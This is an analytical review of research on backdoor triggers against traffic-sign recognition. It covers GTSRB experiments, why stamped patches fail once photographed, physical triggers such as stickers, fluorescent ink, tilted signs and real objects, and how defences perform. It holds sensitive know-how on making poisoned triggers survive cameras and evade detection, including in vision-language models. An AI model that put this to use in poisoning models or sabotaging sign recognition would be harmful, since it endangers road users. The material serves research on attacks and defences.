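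Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary and stricter. Until 2025, according to Euro NCAP, its testers drove a short route of 100 km and often met only one set of road markings per country. In 2026, it made the tests far more comprehensive. Euro NCAP described this as the first time it had checked the accuracy of speed limit information during on-road driving, which seems inconsistent with the earlier route unless that route served a more limited purpose. The July 2026 version of Euro NCAP's protocol, *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance*, treats speed limit information and speed control as separate functions, so a car can display a wrong limit without acting on it.

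What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* reports on a demonstration drive that gives an idea of what these tests measure. Five cars scored between 78% and 92% overall. The lowest-scoring car recognised 76% of the changes in speed limit and showed the correct limit for 80% of the drive. The Mazda CX-80 showed the correct limit for 98% of the drive but scored only 87% overall, so it must have done much worse at recognising changes. Euro NCAP stressed that the route was far shorter than the official one and that the figures don't represent the cars' real performance.

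These percentages can't be compared with the 99% or more that networks reach on GTSRB. A car loses points if it misses a sign, applies a sign meant for another road or relies on an old map, even if its classifier classifies every crop correctly. A long stretch with the wrong limit also counts for more than a short one, while GTSRB gives every image the same weight.

On-road tests would not normally reveal a backdoor either, because the attacker's sticker would not be on the route.

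Such scores also do not show how the software works inside. A car may use a separate sign classifier, a single detector, or a larger network that turns camera images into driving decisions without identifying signs as a separate step. *The Outline of Deception* describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving as purely vision-based and end-to-end, which would fit the third design. But this is a passing remark in the introduction to a paper on adversarial stickers, and an end-to-end system could still have a part that recognises signs, for instance to display them to the driver. Zimmer and colleagues also say that recent Tesla models rely on vision alone, but do not describe how the cars process signs.

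If carmakers abandon separate sign classifiers, cars will no longer have the component that GTSRB most closely matches. An attacker could still poison the training data of an end-to-end system, but that data would consist of driving video and the driver's actions, so changing the label of a cropped stop sign would have no direct equivalent.

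## Why can a stamped trigger fail when a camera photographs it?

GTSRB's creators photographed the signs in 2010 and drew a box around each one. In the standard experiment, years later, a program resizes the picture to 32 × 32 pixels and then stamps the trigger patch on it. The network therefore receives a patch with sharp edges and exact colours, in the same pixels every time.

A sticker on a real sign is there before the camera takes the picture. The light changes its colours, the lens and the car's movement blur it, and the distance and angle determine how many camera pixels it covers. The camera then sets its exposure, the detector draws a box around the sign, and the software resizes the crop. All of these steps affect how the sticker looks in the image the classifier receives.

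In tests on the benchmark, researchers add the trigger after the street scene has been turned into a small image. In an attack on the road, the trigger is already in the scene when the camera photographs it, so it goes through the same capture and processing as the sign. The classifier's results would be the same only if this difference in order had no effect.

A stamped trigger often fails when a camera photographs it. One possible reason is that camera pixels mix colors at the trigger's edges. If half of a pixel covers a white sticker with brightness 250 and the other half covers red paint with brightness 100, the camera records about 175, which matches neither. A stamped patch has no such mixed pixels. Eight of the nine pixels in a 3 × 3 patch are on its edge, so mixing could affect almost the whole trigger.

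Resizing every crop to the same square undoes some of the changes a camera introduces. It removes most of the size difference between near and distant signs, and it largely corrects the narrowing of a sign seen at an angle. But it can't restore lost detail, and the sticker's position in the crop still depends on where the detector draws the box.

### How big would the patch be on a real sign?

The following figures are calculated, not measured. They assume a round sign 600 mm across, centered in a square image, with GTSRB's margin of 10% (at least 5 pixels) on each side.

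A nearby sign 100 pixels wide then has an image 120 pixels wide. Resizing the image to 32 pixels makes the sign 32 × 100/120, or 26.7, pixels wide, so each pixel covers 22.5 mm of the sign. A distant sign 15 pixels wide has an image 25 pixels wide. After resizing, the sign is 19.2 pixels wide, so each pixel covers 31.3 mm.

| | Nearby sign | Distant sign |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the sign in the original image | 100 pixels | 15 pixels |
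| Width of the sign after resizing | 26.7 pixels | 19.2 pixels |
| Real width of a 3 × 3 patch | 67.5 mm | 94 mm |
| Gap between a corner patch and the sign's edge | about 11 cm | about 27 cm |

The last row shows the main problem. The patch's nearest corner is 18.4 pixels from the centre of the image (13 across and 13 down), but the nearby sign reaches only 13.3 pixels from the centre, so the patch is in the background, where there is nothing to stick it to. Cropping out the margin narrows the gap to about 4.5 cm but doesn't close it.

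An attacker could mount a small board beside the sign, but it could not match the stamp at both distances, because it would have to grow from 67.5 to 94 mm and move 16 cm outwards as the car got further away.

An attacker can instead put the sticker on the sign itself, as close to that corner as possible. For the nearby sign, this moves the trigger almost 7 pixels left and 7 up from its position in the training images.

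A trigger on a real sign can shift within the resized image as the camera's distance from the sign changes. Suppose an attacker puts a sticker 150 mm to the right of the sign's centre and 150 mm below it. When the sign is photographed from nearby, the sticker is 6.7 pixels from the centre of the resized image in each direction. From farther away it is 4.8 pixels, because the wider margin around the sign leaves it smaller in the image. The trigger therefore shifts by 1.9 pixels in each direction, or 2.6 diagonally, even though both boxes fit the sign perfectly. A detector whose box is off by a tenth of the image's width would move the trigger by another 3.2 pixels.

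The camera would also lose fine patterns. In the original image of the distant sign, each pixel covers 40 mm, so a 67.5 mm sticker is only 1.7 pixels wide. A 3 × 3 chequered pattern on it would blur into grey, while a plain yellow sticker might still show up as a yellowish spot.

### Where published attacks put the patch

Abad and colleagues list the settings of earlier patch attacks. Most of these attacks place the trigger in the bottom right corner of the image, though Gu and colleagues use the centre as an alternative.

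The corner is also common in experiments on GTSRB. *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) used a white patch in the lower right corner as its baseline. *DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in the same corner. On the nearby sign in the calculation, that square would be about 11 cm wide and would also lie wholly outside the sign. The network tested in *DeepSweep* came from the developers of Neural Cleanse. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes tests on what seems to be the same network, so some of the GTSRB results for corner patches may come from one model.

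### What happens when the patch moves

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) measured how far a trigger could differ from the training version before it stopped working. They used CIFAR-10, not GTSRB. They stamped a black-and-grey square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner, poisoned 25% of the training images, and trained two common types of network.

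The trigger worked on every test image when it was in its usual place. Moving it by 2 or 3 pixels cut its success rate below 50%. On the nearby sign in the calculation, 3 pixels cover less than 7 cm.

They also changed the brightness of the grey pixels. Darkening them sharply lowered the success rate, but lightening them had little effect. This suggests that the attack would fail more often with a sticker in shadow than with one in bright sunlight.

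However, a higher-contrast trigger, a black-and-white square, kept a 100% success rate under every tested shift in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation. The rate also stayed at 100% under random noise so heavy that the network classified only 36.4% of clean images correctly. Position therefore seems to matter more than colour for this kind of trigger, at least within the range tested.

The order of the training steps may exaggerate this sensitivity to position. Li and colleagues randomly shifted the training images before stamping the trigger, so the network only saw the trigger in one place. An attacker who slips already stamped images into a dataset can't control this order. If the victim's program then shifts the images at random, the trigger moves with them, and the network learns to respond to it in several places.

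### Using small shifts as a defence

Li and colleagues used the trigger's fragility to design a defence that needs neither retraining nor knowledge of the trigger. Before classifying an image, the defender shrinks it by a few pixels, then pads it back to full size with black, placing it at a random position within the padding. If a 32 × 32 image is shrunk by 4 pixels to 28 × 28, the patch shrinks from 3 pixels to about 2.6 and usually moves away from the corner.

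This cut the success rate from 100% to 1.6% on one network and 1.5% on the other. Shrinking by only 2 pixels left it at 22.7% and 14.9%. Shrinking by 4 pixels also lowered accuracy on images without the trigger, from 91.9% to 87.6% and from 94.1% to 91.4%.

Mirroring the image worked about as well against the corner patch but had no effect on a symmetrical trigger, which looks the same in a mirror.

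Qiu and colleagues ran the same tests on GTSRB, using 200 images per measurement. Shrinking and padding cut the success rate of their white corner square from 98.5% to 8.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%. Mirroring made the trigger almost useless, but it also cut clean accuracy to 53.5%, as one would expect with road signs.

These results show that the main finding also applies to GTSRB, but not how far the patch must move before it fails. Some triggers survive this test. On CIFAR-10, a watermark across the whole image still worked every time after shrinking and padding. A small computed pattern in the bottom right corner kept a success rate of 98.5%, so being small and in a corner is not enough to make a trigger fragile.

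The watermark's result also doesn't mean that the watermark would work on a road. Shrinking and padding only roughly imitates what happens between a sign and a classifier, and it starts with an image that already contains the complete trigger.

### Training the network to expect a moving trigger

Li and colleagues used the same idea in a second version of the attack, randomly mirroring, shrinking and padding the poisoned images during training so that the network saw the trigger at different positions and sizes. The success rate was 100% with or without either defence. In the earlier notation, they trained the network on T(S(x)) instead of S(x), using simple image edits in place of the camera.

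If only the poisoned images had black borders, the network might learn to treat the border as the trigger. To prevent this, the researchers also transformed the clean training images when they measured how well the attack resisted the defences.

The improvement has limits. When a network was trained with reductions of up to 4 pixels, the attack still worked on test images shrunk by that amount, but its success rate dropped sharply when they were shrunk further. The attacker therefore has to guess the range of conditions in advance. More variation can also require more poisoned images, as Li and colleagues found with a clean-label attack that used few of them.

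On GTSRB, this kind of training seems to reduce clean accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, with 5% of the training images poisoned, it reached a success rate of 90.3% and clean accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 94.8% and 97.4% for an ordinary patch. The difference in clean accuracy is about 650 more misread signs in the test set, which might make a buyer suspicious. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was almost the same for both. If they kept the random mirroring, mirrored signs may explain part of the loss on GTSRB, and an attacker could leave the mirroring out.

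*Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* describes a backdoor in a GTSRB network that is set off by a moving square, with a success rate of 99.78%. This is evidence that such a network can learn a trigger without a fixed position.

The physical test by Li and colleagues was much smaller than their digital ones. They printed a few CIFAR-10 images with the trigger already on them and photographed the prints from near and far. The longer version of their paper adds a few photographs of other subjects. The network trained with transformations put every picture in the target class, while the ordinary backdoored network classified each one correctly.

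This agrees with their explanation, but a few printed pictures aren't enough to establish a success rate. The prints also kept the patch in the corner of the picture, which a round sign doesn't reach. Xu and colleagues later cited this work as showing that existing attacks have only minor effects in the physical world, but the photographs can't support a claim that broad.

### Printing and photographing other stamped triggers

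A larger comparison supports the same conclusion for several more triggers. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers eight stamped attacks on networks trained on pictures of dogs and food. The researchers printed test images bearing the triggers and photographed the prints. The table shows four of the attacks on dog pictures, with 5% of the training images poisoned.

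| Trigger | Success on the files | Success on photographed prints |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white patch | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Faint blend | 97.3% | 26.2% |
| Stripes | 83.6% | 9.5% |
| Pattern made for each image (SSBA) | 99.4% | 0.0% |

The network with the patch backdoor still classified the breed correctly in 81% of the photographed prints that carried the trigger. The photographs were clear enough to recognise the dogs, but the trigger usually failed to change the network's prediction.

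WaNet, the attack that warps the image, kept a success rate of 76.2%. But the network with the WaNet backdoor classified only a third of the photographed clean images correctly, so it was no longer working properly. The reported percentages are consistent with samples as small as 42 dog pictures and 30 food pictures, so the differences between the weaker attacks are uncertain.

Patches did better in another of their experiments, on detectors. Printing and photographing a patch designed to make objects disappear lowered its success rate from 94.7% to 80.3%. The rate for a patch designed to change an object's class fell further, from 76.2% to 27.3%. A detector has to recognise objects anywhere in the frame, which may have made it less sensitive to the patch's position. A trigger that fails on a classifier may therefore still work on a detector.

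### What realistic rendering shows

Photographing thousands of signs with stickers on them would be slow. It is faster to add the stickers to photographs by computer, matching each sign's position, angle and lighting. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) did this for 14,651 signs in street photographs from Mapillary, but it studied adversarial patches, not backdoor triggers.

For each sign, they worked out how a flat patch would look from the camera's position. They then adjusted its brightness with the formula

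P′ = αP + β

where P is the original patch and α and β set its contrast and brightness to match the sign. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, then α = 0.4 and β = 0.1 turn white into 0.5 and black into 0.1. The difference between them falls from 1.0 to 0.4, as it might on a shaded sign.

The method was tested on 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a printed patch. Accounting for perspective reduced the error in the patch's corner positions by about a third compared with only moving and scaling the patch. The method leaves out other effects, such as motion blur.

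Next, they compared patches on these real signs with patches on synthetic signs, made by pasting one drawing of each sign type onto street photographs. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the sign or gave it any wrong class. This is easier than a typical backdoor attack, which must produce one particular wrong class. The small patch measured 10 × 10 inches (about 25 × 25 cm), and the large one was two patches of 10 × 20 inches each.

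| Detector | Small patch, synthetic signs | Small patch, real signs | Large patch, synthetic signs | Large patch, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple test overestimated the attack's success against every detector and was a poor guide to which attacks would work best. On synthetic signs, the small patch was much more successful against YOLOF than against Faster R-CNN, but on real signs it was equally successful against both. Hingun and colleagues also found no clear relationship between synthetic and real results across types of sign, so one can't estimate the real result by subtracting a fixed amount from the synthetic one.

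The large patches lost less of their effect. Even the small patch was almost four times as wide as a 3 × 3 stamp, which is equivalent to 67.5 mm.

In Hingun and colleagues' tests of adversarial patches, lighting mattered more than geometry. When they left out the brightness adjustment, the patches' success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. In the CIFAR-10 results, position mattered and colour hardly did, and two differences between the attacks can explain the contrast. An adversarial patch depends on a computed pattern of colours, while a black-and-white trigger remains easy to recognise in different light. Hingun and colleagues also computed their patches from several images, so the patches already had to work on signs in different positions.

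We can learn little about backdoors from the exact losses, because a backdoor attacker can train the network to recognise a dim or tilted trigger, an advantage that the attackers in this study did not have. But researchers could use the same rendering method to test backdoors, because it adds the sticker before the image is cropped and resized.

### Which triggers can survive a camera?

For a trigger to work on the road, someone must be able to put it on or near a sign, and enough of it must remain in the small image for the network to recognise it. The ratings below are judgements based on the experiments and arithmetic above, not success rates measured on roads.

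| Trigger | Main obstacle | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the corner of the image | It lies outside the sign | Very low |
| Small patch trained in one position on the sign | Each new crop moves it | Low |
| Plain sticker trained at many positions and sizes | Distance or light outside the trained range | Good |
| Faint blend or stripes | They also cover the background, and poor light weakens them | Low |
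| Hidden text or a pattern made for each image | The camera loses the detail, and nobody can print it in advance | Almost none |
| Real object | It may look different from the training images | Fairly good |
| Tilted sign | The network may ignore small angles | Good at large angles |

Using a real object as the trigger avoids the need to find a physical equivalent for a stamp. Wang and colleagues used an image generator to add objects such as red flowers to the training pictures, then photographed real ones. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the real flower activated the backdoor in 65% of 100 photographs, and with 30% poisoned it did so in 89%. The pictures were of dogs, not traffic signs, but the generator had varied the flower's size, position and lighting, which a fixed stamp does not do.

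A tilt can serve as a trigger without any added object. Xu and colleagues rotated 5% of the GTSRB training images by 16 degrees and labelled them as the target class. They rotated the others by random angles of up to 10 degrees and kept their labels. The attack success rate was 99.97% on image files, and the network also classified all their phone photographs of real signs at that angle as the target class. They don't say how many photographs there were.

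Rotating an image file also turns the background, whereas tilting a real sign before photographing it turns only the sign. *Just Rotate it* (2022) reports a test of this difference with a real stop sign and 30 photographs per angle. The best attacks, with tilts of 45 and 90 degrees, kept success rates above 94%, so the networks had mostly learned the angle of the sign itself. Attacks with a 15-degree tilt lost roughly 15 to 40% of their success. One drawback for the attacker is that a sign knocked crooked could set off the backdoor by accident.

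Attackers can also choose a trigger material based on how cameras record it. *FIGhost* (2025) describes a trigger made with fluorescent ink, which lets the attacker choose when to activate it.

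## What have tests with physical triggers found?

Physical triggers have worked in most published tests. Researchers have photographed sticky notes, fluorescent ink, sunglasses and a basketball, and often report success rates above 90%. The most thorough comparison used faces, and the evidence is weakest for road signs, because researchers used few photographs in the road sign tests or didn't report how many.

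### A sticky note on a stop sign

Gu and colleagues trained the detector Faster R-CNN on 8,612 images of American signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They made three backdoored versions meant to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Each used a different trigger, about the size of a sticky note, stamped at the bottom of the sign.

| Stamped trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed limits | Stamped stop signs read as speed limits |
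|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The network with the bomb trigger was 12 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on speed-limit signs, the target class. The overall accuracy hides this drop, but a buyer might notice it by checking each class separately.

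These stamps looked more like real stickers than the usual corner patch on GTSRB images does. Gu and colleagues used the labelled bounding boxes to place each trigger on the sign and scale it to the sign's size, though they couldn't tilt it to match the sign's angle. The trigger therefore appeared at many sizes and in many parts of the frame.

They then stuck an ordinary yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. That figure is the network's confidence in its label for one photograph, not the attack's success rate. A single test can't establish that rate, because an attack that worked on only half of such photographs would still have a 50% chance of succeeding in one test.

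Gu and colleagues don't report how an ordinary network classified the same photograph. A note can cause errors without a backdoor, because it covers part of the sign. In another of their experiments, a stamped yellow square lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. But that network still recognised 81.3% of the stamped stop signs, so the backdoor more likely explains why the photograph was misclassified.

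### Photographs without a trigger

Companies often take a network that someone else has trained and retrain only its last layers for their own task. Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor can partly survive this. After they retrained a backdoored network on Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of clean images correctly but only 61.6% of those stamped with the trigger. For a network without a backdoor, the stamp lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 70.2%.

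In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed a "latent" backdoor to survive when a customer retrains a teacher model into a student model. The backdoor makes the teacher's early layers produce nearly the same internal features for any image with the trigger as for a picture of the target, such as an American stop sign. The teacher doesn't need a class for stop signs. If the customer adds one during retraining and leaves the early layers unchanged, the student classifies any image with the trigger as a stop sign.

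The teacher model was trained on GTSRB and the student model on 17 classes of American signs from LISA. The attack had a success rate of 100%, and the student classified 88.8% of ordinary images correctly.

In the attack that Yao and colleagues present as real-world, the trigger was added to the images digitally. It was a computed square in the bottom right corner, covering 4% of the image, as in all their experiments. The real-world part was a set of phone photographs of stop signs on an American street, which they used to build the target's features into the teacher model. (They give the number of photographs as 10 in one place and 16 in another.) With only one photograph, the average success rate was 67.1%.

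The experiment therefore supports the claim that an attacker can collect pictures of the target with a phone. It did not test whether a camera would capture the trigger well enough to set off the backdoor.

Other results from Yao and colleagues suggest that capturing the trigger with a camera could weaken the attack. The attack depended on a carefully computed pattern, and with random patterns it succeeded less than 20% of the time on signs. On faces, blurring the test images weakened the attack faster than it reduced accuracy. They rejected blurring as a defence because accuracy had fallen below 65% by the time the success rate was under 20%. Blur could still hinder an attacker, because pictures taken from a moving car aren't always sharp.

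### A printed sheet and a model car

Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *PatchBackdoor*, tried to get the same behaviour from an unmodified network. They printed a computed pattern on a sheet of A4 paper and placed it below road signs, in view of the camera. They designed the pattern to cause an error only when a model car also appeared in the picture.

The researchers photographed various signs from different angles and trained their own sign classifier for the test. With the sheet in place, the classifier identified 90.73% of the pictures correctly when the car was absent and misread every picture when the car was present.

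These numbers are hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many signs or photographs they used, how far away the camera was, or how accurate the classifier was without the sheet. They also count any wrong answer as a success, and the classifier already misread about 9% of the pictures without the car.

This attack resembles an adversarial patch that a second object switches on. It is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because the attacker does not change the training data or the model. The attacker needs a copy of the network's weights to compute the pattern, and the sheet has to stay in view of the camera. Yuan and colleagues mention that it could be placed on a car's bonnet.

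The experiment is still relevant to physical triggers because of how the researchers prepared the sheet. They photographed a printed test card where the sheet would go, measured how printing and photographing had changed its shape and colours, and allowed for those changes when computing the pattern. They don't report a sign test without this step, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the 100%.

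### A picture of a basketball and a real one

In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how distance and angle affect a trigger. They used the detector YOLOv5, trained on photographs of everyday objects, not road signs. Their two backdoors disable the whole detector when the trigger appears anywhere in the frame. One floods the output with false detections, and the other makes the detector miss nearly everything. On edited image files, the first cut the detector's average precision from about 34 to 2.1, and the second cut it to 8.5.

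Next, they filmed triggers with a camera, taking 100 consecutive frames in each of five distance ranges between 1 and 5 metres, and in each of five angle ranges. Four of the triggers were fixed patterns, and the fifth was a real basketball. For the basketball test, they trained the detector on images in which an image generator had inserted many slightly different basketballs.

The table shows the success rates for the five distance ranges, which seem to run from nearest to farthest, and the averages for distance and angle.

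| Trigger | Range 1 | Range 2 | Range 3 | Range 4 | Range 5 | Average, distance | Average, angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 54.1% | 82.8% | 31.7% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| "Kitty" picture | 52.4% | 84.3% | 24.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 49.7% |
| Basketball picture | 53.9% | 90.1% | 39.6% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Random pattern | 61.3% | 72.2% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 26.7% |
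| Real basketball | 53.7% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 86.7% | 40.5% | 75.0% | 76.3% |

All the fixed patterns worked well in one range of distance and failed completely in the farthest range, which was no more than 5 metres away. Angle had a similar effect. The patterns succeeded in 88 to 95% of frames in the middle range of angles, presumably seen from the front, but in 17% or fewer in the outermost ranges. The real basketball succeeded in at least 58% of frames at every angle.

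Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the varied basketballs in the training images. This is plausible, but they also changed the trigger. A flat picture viewed at 30 degrees to its surface looks half as wide as from the front, while a ball looks equally wide from every side. Some of the improvement across angles may therefore come from the ball's shape, which a flat sticker on a sign would not have.

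Size might explain the better results at a distance, because a larger object stays visible from farther away, but the shape doesn't explain them. Zhang and colleagues don't give the size of the ball or the pictures. They could have separated these effects by showing the real ball to the detector trained on the fixed picture.

The number of frames also makes the test look larger than it was. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, like the images in a GTSRB track. A hundred of them amount to a few seconds of video, perhaps of a single scene. (Exactly 100 frames would give whole percentages, so the published rates may be averages of several recordings.)

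### Fluorescent ink on a sign

*FIGhost* is the most relevant of these studies to GTSRB because it used the benchmark for training and real signs for testing. The trigger is a heart drawn on the upper half of the sign in fluorescent ink, which is invisible in ordinary light and turns red under an ultraviolet lamp.

The researchers backdoored two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11, and two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about pictures. They trained versions of each on GTSRB and on another sign collection, TSRD. They designed the backdoors to hide a sign, make a blank board look like a sign, or make one sign look like another.

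To prepare the models for real conditions, the researchers photographed the glowing ink at different distances and under different lighting, and used software to fill in the steps between the photographs. They then scaled the resulting hearts to fit each sign and added them to the training images.

The main test in *FIGhost* used 104 photographs of signs measuring 60 × 60 cm, with the camera and the lamp both 5 metres away. Attack success rates ranged from 94.23% to 100% across all the models, training sets and attack aims. On clean images, the detectors' average precision fell by a mean of only 0.14 points.

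Each attack worked on between 98 and 104 of the 104 photographs (94.23% to 100%). The researchers suggest that results differed between models trained on TSRD and those trained on GTSRB because TSRD has more classes. But the difference is never more than five photographs, so chance could explain much of the variation.

The test conditions were also favourable to the attack. The light level was 1,000 lux, roughly that of a heavily overcast day, and ink that glows under a lamp would be harder to see in sunshine. In a separate test, the attack's success rate dropped sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. The researchers argue that this doesn't matter much, because cars make decisions only after they get close enough to recognise a sign. Whether they are right depends on how far away a particular car recognises signs and whether it keeps an earlier correct reading.

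Signs are also easier to detect in GTSRB images than on the road, because the sign fills much of each image and leaves little background to search. The detectors' near-perfect average precision on ordinary images (above 99) probably reflects this.

These models usually responded to the ink at 5 metres. The main results don't include success rates for the same triggers on edited image files, so we don't know how much photographing the triggers weakened the attack.

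### Lasers and tilted signs

*FIGhost* lists two earlier physical backdoors against sign recognition, one using stickers and the other a laser pointer. An attacker can switch on a laser when a particular car approaches, whereas a sticker affects every passing car until someone removes it. But people can see the laser and may trace it to the attacker. An ultraviolet lamp is harder to notice, but the attacker has to put the ink on the sign beforehand.

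When the trigger is the sign's tilt, the camera does not have to capture a small pattern. Xu and colleagues found that a 16-degree rotation also worked in phone photographs. In *Just Rotate it*, however, a 15-degree tilt had a high success rate on image files but a lower one on a real stop sign.

### Real objects on faces

Wenger and colleagues ran the most systematic test of physical triggers. They took 3,205 phone photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of the photographs and one of seven triggers in the rest: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, white tape, a bandana, earrings or one of two temporary tattoos.

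The researchers started with three networks that could already recognise faces and retrained their last layers on the ten volunteers. For each object, they made each volunteer the target in turn and averaged the results. The table gives the attack success rates at a poisoning rate of 25%.

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
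| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

At this rate, about 240 photographs per object (calculated from the totals) remained for testing, more than twice as many as in the main *FIGhost* test. Clean accuracy was 99 to 100% without a backdoor. With one, it stayed at 98% or more for the six successful objects on VGG16, but fell as low as 90% on the other two networks.

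Each person's training and test pictures came from the same collection, which may have made the test easier than one in a new place. Wenger and colleagues therefore also filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a different setting, with a different phone. The backdoor still worked on 95% of the stills.

The researchers blurred, compressed and added noise to the test images to check the effect of poor image quality. The sunglasses and bandana still worked as triggers even when the networks began to misidentify people without triggers. For some of the smaller objects, the attack's success rate fell roughly as accuracy on images without triggers fell. A sticker on a distant sign is more like these smaller objects than like sunglasses or a bandana.

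The researchers also tried a yellow smiley sticker on nine kinds of everyday objects, such as mugs and backpacks. The attack's success rate reached about 90% once more than 5% of the training images were poisoned. But the researchers took the pictures with stickers themselves and used ImageNet for the clean ones, so the network could have learned to recognise their surroundings or camera instead of the sticker. They don't report a test on their own photographs without stickers, which would have shown whether this happened.

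### The position of the trigger

The earrings failed mainly because of their position. When Wenger and colleagues used software to move them to the middle of the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses from the face to the neck lowered it from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana lowered it from 98% to 72%. The network relied on the centre of the face to recognise people and made little use of the edges.

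Some triggers placed off the face still had success rates of 95% or more on DenseNet, but clean accuracy dropped to between 63% and 82%. The researchers think the network had learned to connect parts of the faces themselves with the target, so it also misidentified people without a trigger. Such a backdoor would look effective if judged only by its attack success rate.

By analogy, an attacker should put a trigger on a sign, not on its post. The analogy is imperfect, since stamps in the corner of GTSRB images work very well though they usually lie outside the sign. One likely reason for the difference is that Wenger and colleagues changed only the last layers of networks that had already learned to concentrate on faces. Researchers usually train GTSRB networks from scratch, so these networks can learn to use a corner as easily as the sign.

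### Pasted objects and accidental triggers

A real attacker may be unable to photograph many people wearing a trigger. Wenger and colleagues therefore photographed sunglasses and a bandana on a blank background, cut them out with software and pasted them onto ordinary portraits. They trained networks with these images at poisoning rates of up to 40%, then tested them with both pasted and real objects. The attack's success rates with pasted and real objects rose together and were both high.

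This is the closest any of these studies comes to directly comparing a digital and a physical trigger on the same networks, and it suggests that the difference can be small. However, the conditions favoured the attacker, because both objects cover much of the face and the 224 × 224 pixel portraits were far more detailed than a 32 × 32 sign image. Wenger and colleagues also randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored the poisoned training images, so the pasted objects appeared in varying positions during training.

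When the trigger is a real object, similar objects can set off the backdoor by accident, which is usually not a problem with a computed pattern. The researchers photographed the volunteers with 26 other accessories. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor in over 50% of cases. The sunglasses backdoor responded to them about 20% of the time.

The sunglasses did better because three of the volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean training pictures, which taught the networks that glasses alone don't indicate the target. When the researchers removed these three people from the training data, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses they tried activated the backdoor every time. They reduced the problem for the bandana by adding correctly labelled pictures of people in five other bandanas.

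Road signs often have stickers on them, so a backdoor that responds to any yellowish sticker could cause errors long before the attacker uses it, and the manufacturer might investigate. GTSRB contains a few correctly labelled signs with stickers, which may help the attacker by training the network to ignore most other stickers.

### Defences against physical triggers

Wenger and colleagues tested four defences on the six objects that worked as triggers. Three of them, Neural Cleanse, activation clustering and spectral signatures, have also been tried on GTSRB. The fourth, STRIP, blends each incoming image with several clean ones. If the network keeps predicting the same class, STRIP flags the image as suspicious, because a strong trigger may be determining the prediction.

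| Object | Networks flagged by Neural Cleanse | Poisoned images found by spectral signatures | Poisoned images found by activation clustering | Triggered images found by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
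| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Neural Cleanse found a backdoor in only 10 of 60 networks, with ten networks tested per object. Removing the images that spectral signatures identified and retraining the network lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%. By contrast, in the GTSRB tests by Qi and colleagues, activation clustering and spectral signatures both removed nearly all the images with an ordinary opaque patch.

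Wenger and colleagues argue that this happens because sunglasses, unlike a block of bright pixels, resemble things the network has learned from ordinary pictures, so they activate many of the same neurons as a clean face. They think STRIP fails because a real object becomes hard to see once another image is blended over it.

The high poisoning rate may be just as important for the two filters. At 25%, the poisoned images outnumber the target person's own clean images by more than three to one:

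25 / (25 + 75/10) ≈ 77%

Both filters are designed to find a small group of unusual images within a class, but here the clean images were the small group. This would also explain why activation clustering wrongly flagged 58 to 74% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues poisoned only about 0.5% of their images, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show that physical triggers are harder to filter out than stamped ones. A fair test would poison the same share of images with each kind of trigger.

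STRIP did poorly against the fluorescent ink attack too, lowering its average success rate by only 2.88 percentage points. Compressing the images had almost no effect on the attack, which is unsurprising because compression mostly removes fine detail and the trigger is a large red heart.

### How strong is the evidence?

The results fit the idea that physical triggers work when training prepares the network for how the trigger will look on camera. The black-and-white patch that failed on every photographed print of a dog had a fixed form and position in training. The patterns that stopped working within 5 metres had a fixed appearance, although the attack was designed to work wherever they appeared in the frame. By contrast, the fluorescent heart, the real basketball and the objects on faces all varied in the training images.

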